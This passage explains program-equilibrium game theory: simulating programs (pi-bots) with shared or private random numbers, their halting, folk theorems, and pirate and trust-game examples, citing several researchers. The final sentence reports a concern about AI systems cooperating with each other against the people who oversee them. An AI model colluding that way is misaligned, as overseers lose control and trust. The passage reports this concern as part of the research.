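1. **Round 1.** Player 1's program removes the first two numbers and runs all three programs on the sequence that starts with 0.02. Their time step is 0. Player 1 does nothing, player 2 defects and player 3 cooperates.
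2. **Round 2.** Player 1's program removes only the first number and runs all three programs on 0.38, 0.02 and so on. Their time step is 1, so the π-bots among them first run everyone on the sequence that starts with 0.02 and find the result of round 1. Player 1 then punishes player 2, player 2 defects and player 3 defects.
3. **The actual game.** Player 1's program has a record of two rounds. Both opponents defected in round 2, but only player 2 did so in round 1. Player 1 therefore punishes player 2.

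Player 3's program goes through the same steps, gets the same record, and defects. Player 2 gets 5. DefectBot gets 11 only if the first number is below 0.05, so it averages 5.3, less than the 6 from cooperating.

Waiting for a better moment to defect doesn't help player 2, because its program can't tell whether another program is simulating it. Whatever its time step, the run has probability ε of being the actual game. A first defection therefore gains 5 with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε, the run is a simulation that the programs above it will respond to, and player 2 ends up with 5 instead of 6. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 5ε is at most 1 − ε, or

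ε ≤ 1/6.

The record is also useful with only two players. Because the correlated version has every player's moves from every earlier round, it works with grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, which the original π-bot couldn't use.

### Why private random numbers count as a deviation

Each program also has a private random sequence that the other players don't receive, so a program that simulates another has to supply a substitute. The correlated π-bot gives every program it runs the same sequence, its own private one.

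Suppose two friends each toss a private coin to decide which of two cafés to go to. Their tosses are independent, so they meet half the time. In a simulation, both receive the same private random numbers, so a record of such simulations would misleadingly show them meeting every time.

Cooper and colleagues therefore hide any action that might depend on a program's private sequence of numbers. If a simulated program reads its private sequence, the simulation returns a marker instead of the action. This happens even if the program then ignores the numbers, because no general method can decide whether a program's output depends on the numbers it reads. Passing the sequence to another simulation doesn't count as reading it.

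The players' strategies treat an unexpected marker as a deviation and punish it. Oesterheld explains why with an example in his interview with Filan. Suppose there are 20 resources a player might steal from, and the others can prevent a theft only by being at the right one. A player who chooses among them at random, in a way the others can't predict, is already suspicious.

Punishment may have to be random, because a predictable one might be easy to avoid. The punishers then read their private numbers, and the record contains markers for them too. Another program has to recognise these markers as part of a punishment, which it can do by checking who deviated first. Every correlated π-bot still gets the same record, because the markers don't depend on the private numbers. Punishment could end once the deviator has certainly lost more than it gained, as long as the punishers assume the worst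 about any action they can't see.

Filan doubts that independent authors would all think of this rule, since a player might reasonably feel that their private random numbers are their own business. Oesterheld accepts the point and suggests that players needn't punish private randomness in games where it does no harm. For example, a program that has to choose a password has a good reason to use private randomness. If it used the shared sequence, everyone could work out the password, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from logging in.

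### Halting and running time

Cooper and colleagues prove that any number of correlated π-bots halt against each other with probability 1, as long as every ε is above 0. The players can use different values of ε. Suppose the sequence begins 0.71, 0.22, 0.08, 0.02, and three players use 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Their programs start with time steps of 1, 2 and 3. Each simulation starts closer to 0.02 in the sequence than the program that runs it. A program that reaches 0.02 doesn't simulate anyone, because 0.02 is below every player's ε.

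One player can also use a different kind of program, such as a naive simulator that runs one of the other players' programs on the full sequence and copies its action. The naive simulator removes no numbers, but the correlated π-bots it runs always remove at least one, so the simulations still reach the end. Cooper and colleagues' theorem covers any program for this player that doesn't run itself directly, makes a finite number of calls, halts whenever those calls do, and removes no more than some fixed number of random numbers at a time.

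A program that halts with probability 1 can still take a very long time to do so. With *n* players, a program at time step *T* starts (*n* + 1)^*T* − 1 simulations, counting those inside other simulations. In a three-player game, that means 15 simulations for *T* = 2 and over a million for *T* = 10. At ε = 0.05, the average *T* is 19, which would require about 275 billion. Each extra time step roughly quadruples the number of simulations but is only slightly less likely than the one before, so the expected running time is infinite.

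Nearly all of these simulations are repeats. In the example with *T* = 2, the 15 simulations include only six different ones, since three programs each run on two shortened sequences. A program that stores each result and looks it up the next time needs at most *nT* simulations:

| Time step (three players) | Simulations without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 30 |
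| 19 | about 275 billion | 57 |

With stored results, the expected running time is finite. If the strategies can process a record in polynomial time, the expected running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value in use. Storing results doesn't help BranchingFairBot, because each of its simulations makes new random draws and has to run separately.

### The folk theorem

The correlated π-bots can reach almost every outcome that CliqueBot-style programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove that if a set of payoffs is feasible and gives every player more than their minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of correlated π-bots achieves it, provided they all use the same small enough ε. Feasible payoffs include averages of several outcomes, because the players can use the shared numbers to choose between them. For example, two friends who prefer different cafés could go to each one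 half the time and still always meet.

The proof relies on the fact that if all players but one use correlated π-bots with the same ε, average payoffs are the same as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The remaining player can submit any program that halts against the others. Its action at time step *t* counts as the player's move in round *t* + 1, so a new program can't achieve anything that a repeated-game strategy couldn't. Cooper and colleagues then adapt the folk theorem for repeated games to allow for hidden actions. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if anyone deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on.

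In the punishment game, the minimax payoffs are 0 for player 1 and 5 for each of the others, so the theorem covers the cooperative outcome, in which every player gets 6. The theorem also covers Cooper and colleagues' game of three pirates dividing their gold, where cooperation depends on the shared numbers.

However, the theorem doesn't make cooperation the likely result. Without any simulation, players 2 and 3 would defect and get 8 each rather than 6. Only player 1 does better in the cooperative equilibrium. Players 2 and 3 could also cooperate only one time in ten, using the shared numbers to choose when. They would then get 7.8 each and player 1 only 0.6, and the theorem supports this outcome too. It doesn't determine whether players 2 and 3 would submit the more generous programs, which is a matter for bargaining.

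### A device that reads the call stack

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had already used shared randomness to make several programs stop together. They studied players with private information. In their main example, two countries may go to war over a territory. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, and the other country could attack there. The first country could safely let the inspectors in if it could make this depend on how the other country would respond.

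Each program checks whether the others would reveal their information and play their part in an agreed outcome. If so, it does the same. To keep the simulations from going on forever, a shared device draws one random number for each level of simulation. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next, and the simulations end once two successive numbers are both below ε.

The programs need two low numbers in a row because they can't cooperate without a simulation until they have each other's information, and one level has to reveal that information before another can use it. This makes the simulations much deeper. At ε = 0.05, getting two low numbers in a row takes 420 levels on average, compared with 20 for a single one.

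The programs also form only an approximate equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can gain more than

*ū*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching, where *ū* is the highest payoff in the game. If that payoff is 4, the limit is about 0.43 for ε = 0.05 and about 0.08 for ε = 0.01. But with ε = 0.01, two low numbers in a row take about 10,000 levels on average.

Cooper and colleagues compare the two approaches in detail. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a device to make the programs stop, while correlated π-bots stop by shortening the sequence themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that programs can observe each other's probabilities of choosing each action, whereas a correlated π-bot sees only single actions. A program that knows these probabilities needs to simulate each opponent only once, one level down, before either playing the agreed outcome or punishing. Correlated π-bots keep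 a full record, so they can use a wider range of strategies, such as punishments that end. But they aren't designed for private information, the problem DiGiovanni and Clifton set out to solve.

### How much the players have to agree on

Two people who write ordinary ε-grounded FairBots don't have to agree on anything beyond the general idea. Filan worries that the correlated version gives up much of this advantage. There are many public sources of random numbers, and none is the obvious choice. Even if both people chose the same source, they would have to convert its output into numbers in the same way and compare those numbers with ε at the same points.

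Oesterheld agrees that this is a disadvantage compared with the original π-bots. The folk theorem depends on the match with repeated games, which requires everyone to use the same numbers and the same ε. He adds that programs with different values of ε still halt, but that it becomes hard to say in general how they will play.

The harm depends on the strategies. If everyone cooperates until someone defects, players with different values of ε have records of different lengths, but all of them contain only cooperation. Taking turns is more fragile. Suppose two friends plan to go to the first café in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. One uses ε = 0.05, the other uses 0.3, and the sequence begins 0.71, 0.22, 0.02. The first friend's program has a time step of 2, so it is in round 3, while the second friend's has a time step of 1, so it is in round 2. Each program's record also shows the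 other friend at the wrong café in an earlier round. If their strategies punish deviations, both programs will punish a friend who was following the plan.

DiGiovanni and Clifton face a similar problem. They expect that independently trained AI agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate. Their programs reduce the need for coordination because they respond to what other programs do, however those programs are written. But when more than one outcome seems fair, the developers still have to settle on the same one or allow for several.

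Filan also asked what happens if two players use different public sources. Oesterheld first answered that the programs would halt when both sequences reached a low number. He corrected this in a note added to the transcript. Each program passes its own sequence to everyone it simulates, so its simulations halt as usual and produce a consistent record. But the other player's program produces a different record from different numbers, so the two actual moves are no more coordinated than if the players had used private random numbers.

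## What is lost when players have no shared random numbers?

Players who can't agree on a shared random sequence can still use the same method with their own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues call this version the uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot (here, the uncorrelated π-bot). It works like the correlated π-bot, except that each program passes its private sequence to the programs it simulates. The results on halting and running time still hold.

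But the record is no longer a good guide to what happens in the actual game. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls the simulated history "complete fiction" and describes two players who want to punish a third, Alice, if she defects. In one player's simulations, Alice defects and both players punish her together, while in the other's, everyone cooperates. In the actual game, the first player therefore punishes Alice and the second doesn't, and Alice's action depends on a third set of random numbers that neither of them has.

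### Three pirates and their gold

Cooper and colleagues use a game to show how much this can matter. Three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the one with the lawyer, 10 for each of the others |
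| At least one defects, at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for each defector, but only for the first two in numerical order; 0 for everyone else |
| Two or three hire lawyers | 9 each |

All three pirates would like an agreement to cooperate, because any other result leaves at least one of them with fewer than 10 pieces. In the ordinary game, the agreement wouldn't hold, because any pirate could get 14 by defecting alone. If all three hire lawyers, no pirate can gain by changing only their own choice, but each gets only 9.

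With shared random numbers, correlated π-bots can enforce the agreement. Each program cooperates until it finds a deviation in the record, and then hires a lawyer. The first program to defect gains 4 pieces if the defection happens in the actual game, which has probability ε, and loses 1 otherwise, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5. The punishment works because the other two programs have the same record and therefore hire their lawyers together. If only one of them hired a lawyer, the defector would still get 14 pieces.

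With private numbers, pirate 1 can profit from the following program:

```
PrivateDefector(all programs, own sequence):
    find the first number below ε
    if the next number is below 0.75: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

The other pirates' programs never shorten their sequences beyond the first number below ε, so the number after it stays in place. PrivateDefector therefore reads the same number and acts the same way in every round they simulate. A long record gives them no more information about PrivateDefector than a single round does.

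Suppose ε = 0.05 and pirate 2's sequence begins 0.71, 0.38, 0.02, 0.90. Pirate 2's program simulates two rounds. PrivateDefector reads 0.90 in both, so the record contains only cooperation. Pirate 3's sequence begins 0.55, 0.01, 0.20, so its program simulates one round and finds a defection. Pirate 3 hires a lawyer while pirate 2 cooperates. If pirate 1 defects based on its own numbers, it gets 14 and the other two get nothing.

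Pirate 1 defects in the actual game with probability 3/4. Each of the other pirates also finds a defection with probability 3/4, if we ignore the small chance that their program stops without simulating, which would only help pirate 1. These three events are independent.

If the others respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates, which averages 13. Its expected payoff is

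9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10 3/4.

If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, because it comes first in the order. When it cooperates, it gets 10 only if both of the others cooperate, which has probability 1/16. Its expected payoff is

3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32.

Cooper and colleagues check that mixing the two responses doesn't help. Pirate 1 therefore gets at least 10 21/32, more than the 10 from cooperating, and no choice of ε makes full cooperation an equilibrium of uncorrelated π-bots.

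Pirate 1 has to choose the frequency of its defections with some care:

| How often pirate 1 defects | Its payoff if the others respond with lawyers | Its payoff if they respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100% | 9 | 14 |

Defecting in return deters a pirate who defects rarely, and hiring lawyers deters one who defects nearly always, but neither response works against a pirate who defects between about 69% and 88% of the time. With shared random numbers, pirate 1 couldn't exploit this gap. Whenever it defected in the actual game, both of the others would find the same defection in their records and hire lawyers, unless the programs had stopped immediately.

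### Which payoffs are still possible

Without shared random numbers, players can only reach payoffs that independent choices can produce. For example, two friends who choose independently can't split their visits equally between two cafés and still always meet.

To sustain the payoffs, the other players also need responses that make deviations like pirate 1's unprofitable, whatever their probability. If a player deviates with some probability, each of the others detects a deviation with at most that probability, independently of what the others detect and of what happens in the actual game.

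In symbols, let s_i be the strategy that player i should follow and v_i the payoff it brings. Suppose player i deviates with probability q and then plays d, and let P_j(d) be player j's average response to d. For each player i, there must be responses P_j such that for every q and every d,

u_i((1 − q)s_i + qd, (1 − q)s_j + qP_j(d) for every other player j) ≤ v_i,

where u_i is player i's average payoff when everyone chooses independently.

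Cooper and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for an equilibrium of uncorrelated π-bots. It becomes sufficient, for small enough ε, if the right-hand side is v_i − λq for some positive number λ, so that deviating always lowers the player's payoff in proportion to the deviation's frequency. Their printed statement has the sign of λq reversed, but the proof requires a loss. The two conditions differ only in borderline cases, where a player can deviate with no loss or almost none.

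There is a simpler test for rare deviations. When q is very small, a game hardly ever contains both a deviation and a response, or two responses. We can therefore treat their effects separately, taking what the player gains by deviating when nobody responds and subtracting what they lose from each response when everyone else follows the plan. If the result is positive even for the harshest responses, the payoffs cannot be achieved.

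A pirate who defects rarely gains 4. Responding with lawyers subtracts nothing from that gain, because one lawyer makes no difference. Responding by defecting subtracts 10 for each of the other two pirates, which is more than enough to deter the pirate. In the interview, Oesterheld says rare deviations are usually harder to deter, but in the pirate game frequent ones are.

### When separate punishments are enough

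Shared numbers are unnecessary in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds for uncorrelated π-bots too in these games. Average payoffs depend only on how often each player takes each action, and every program chooses its actions with the same frequencies whether the numbers are private or shared. On average, it therefore makes no difference if a punishment falls in a game where the punished player cooperated.

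The prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs is one of these games, and the punishment game from the previous section is another. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting there and loses 3 each time player 1 or player 3 responds. If it defects with probability *q*, each of the others finds this with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), so its average gain is at most

5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. With ε = 0.05, a player 2 that defects in half of all games averages 5.65 instead of 6. Sometimes it gets away with defecting and sometimes it suffers both punishments after cooperating, but overall it loses.

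Even in games without this property, uncorrelated π-bots can do things that Oesterheld's original π-bots can't. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which player 1 receives $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2. Money that player 1 sends doubles to $6. Player 2 then either greedily keeps $4 and returns $2, or charitably keeps $2 and returns $4:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
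|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends the money | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

A natural compromise is for player 2 to be charitable about half the time. Player 2's program can do this by alternating between charity and greed at each time step, starting with charity. Player 1's program sends the money unless player 2 was greedy in the latest simulated round when it should have been charitable.

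For ε = 0.05, player 2 is charitable in about 51% of games. Player 1 averages $3.03, slightly more than it would get by keeping the money, and player 2 averages $2.97. If player 2 switched to a program that is always greedy, player 1 would keep the money about 49% of the time, and player 2's average would fall to $2.05.

The original π-bot can't enforce this compromise because its one simulation shows only what player 2 did, not which round it was. A rule that punishes greed would also punish the greedy rounds that are part of the compromise, while a rule that ignores greed would let player 2 be greedy every time.

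### Simulating more than once

A second trust game gives player 2 a stronger temptation. It can now keep all $6, or return $4 and keep $2:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends the money | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Both players would rather have a fair exchange than no exchange, but uncorrelated π-bots can't sustain it. Greed gains player 2 $4 when player 1 sends the money, while a punishment costs it only $2. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q* and player 1 keeps the money after finding greed in a simulation, player 2 averages

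(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*².

Player 2 gets the most, $2.25, when *q* = 1/4. Player 1 then averages $3, no more than it would get by always keeping the money.

The players can solve the problem if only one of them simulates. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair and never runs anything. Player 1's program runs it twice, once with the odd-numbered entries of its random sequence and once with the even-numbered ones, and sends the money only if player 2 is fair both times. A player 2 that is greedy with probability *q* now averages

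(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is less than 2 for every *q* above 0. Player 1 gets $4, the most it can get in this game, so neither player can gain by switching.

In this solution, unlike with uncorrelated π-bots, player 1 takes several independent samples of player 2's behaviour, and the two programs simulate to different depths. Oesterheld points out that if only one player simulates, that player could run 10,000 simulations. If both programs took several fresh samples of each other, they would have the same problem as BranchingFairBot, unless each program sampled the other only at time steps earlier than its own.

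Many samples would also let each of the other two pirates' programs detect that PrivateDefector defects about three quarters of the time. Both could then hire lawyers in every game. But pirate 1 has another way to decide when to defect, and extra samples don't help the other pirates against that method.

### Why no amount of simulation saves the pirates

Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on what they call simulationist programs, which learn about the other programs only by running them. The theorem covers programs whose halting does not depend on the outputs of their simulations, which excludes programs that run forever as a punishment.

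The proof uses the maximum depth of a program's simulations as a time step, even if the program's code has no explicit time step. This depth is the length of the longest chain of nested runs that the program starts, so a program that simulates nobody has depth 0. The depth can vary with the program's random numbers.

A player could submit a new program that first runs the original one and measures its depth. If the depth is below some threshold *t*, the new program does what the original would have done. Otherwise, it deviates. Another player's program can detect this deviation only if its own depth is at least *t* + 1, because every run inside a simulation has a smaller depth than the program that started it. All simulations run by a program with depth *t* would show the original behaviour, no matter how many it ran.

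So the player deviates with the probability of reaching depth *t*, and each other player can respond with at most the probability of reaching depth *t* + 1. Since their random numbers are private, the players reach these depths independently. In an equilibrium, no player can gain from such a deviation at any threshold.

Now suppose that three simulationist programs always cooperate in the pirate game. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to defecting at depth *t* or more, which the program reaches with some probability *p* of at least 3/4.

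1. The other two can't deter this by defecting. Pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. They have to use lawyers.
2. The lawyers work only together. Even if pirate 3 always finds the defection, pirate 2 has to find it with some probability *b* that is high enough. Pirate 1 gets 9*b* + (1 − *b*)(10 + 4*p*), and this is at most 10 only if *b* ≥ 4*p*/(4*p* + 1). Since *p* is at least 3/4, *b* must also be at least 3/4.
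3. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at that depth, and by the same calculation pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches so often.

Pirates 1 and 2 could deter each other from cheating only if each simulated more deeply than the other, which is impossible for programs that halt.

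Programs like CliqueBot don't have this problem. If pirate 1 submits a different text, both of the others detect the change in every game and hire lawyers together, without random numbers. So Tennenholtz's folk theorem still covers full cooperation among the pirates. Extra spaces don't affect programs that simulate each other, but without shared random numbers these programs can't reach an outcome that all three pirates want. The pirates could build a shared sequence from random seeds in their programs, as described earlier, but the programs would then have to read the seeds in each other's code instead of only running it.

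### What nobody has worked out yet

The theorem rules out some equilibria of simulationist programs, but Cooper and colleagues don't know whether programs exist for all the equilibria it doesn't rule out. One difficulty is that the players may need quite different distributions of depth.

One example is a game between a government and 99 citizens. The government chooses democracy or dictatorship, and each citizen pays or evades taxes. The government gains 1 point from choosing dictatorship, but it loses 100 if all 99 citizens evade. If only some of them evade, the government loses 10 in a democracy and nothing in a dictatorship. A citizen gains 1 by evading in a democracy. In a dictatorship, a citizen loses 0.1 by paying and 10 by evading.

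If everyone stops with a fixed probability at each level, as the π-bots do, a democracy in which everyone pays is impossible, because it would require two contradictory things. To deter a government that is a dictatorship in 93% of games, all 99 citizens have to respond at once, so some of them must simulate more deeply than the government. But if a citizen evades very rarely, they risk losing only 0.1 point when the government responds. To deter them, the government has to respond at least ten times as often as they evade, so it must simulate more deeply than the citizens.

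The theorem doesn't rule out a different arrangement, in which the government simulates nobody in 80% of games while the citizens always simulate at least one level. A government that deviates above some depth must then be a dictatorship either in every game, which all the citizens will find out, or in at most 20% of games. In the second case, some citizens will evade taxes while it is still a democracy, and it loses more from this than it gains by deviating.

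For two players, the theorem does not rule out a large class of good outcomes. These give both players more than their minimax payoffs, and any change to them makes at least one player worse off. Examples are mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the fair exchange in the second trust game. It is not known whether simulationist programs can always reach such outcomes.

Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might get further. It takes many samples of the other programs at early time steps and only one at each later step, so its simulations still end. It also checks whether each simulated program acted correctly given the results of that program's own simulations, so that it doesn't punish players for punishing someone else. They conjecture which equilibria such programs could support but haven't proved the conjecture.

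In the interview, Oesterheld says he is fairly sure that proof-based programs with access to shared random numbers could achieve the full folk theorem, perhaps by borrowing the idea of random stopping, but he knows of no paper that proves it. He also has mixed feelings about folk theorems, because they allow so many bad outcomes and because having more equilibria makes it harder for players to settle on the same one.

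Giving programs less information might help with this. Oesterheld mentions work on cooperation between programs that learn only how similar they are to each other. In some of those results, only good equilibria remain. One could also test the idea with language models whose prompts are public but whose parameters are private.

Duclaux and colleagues have since studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent, though they use proofs instead of simulation. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, with more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and the programs that spread through a simulated population cooperated more. They don't think this is always good, because they are mainly concerned about AI systems that cooperate with each other against the people overseeing them.
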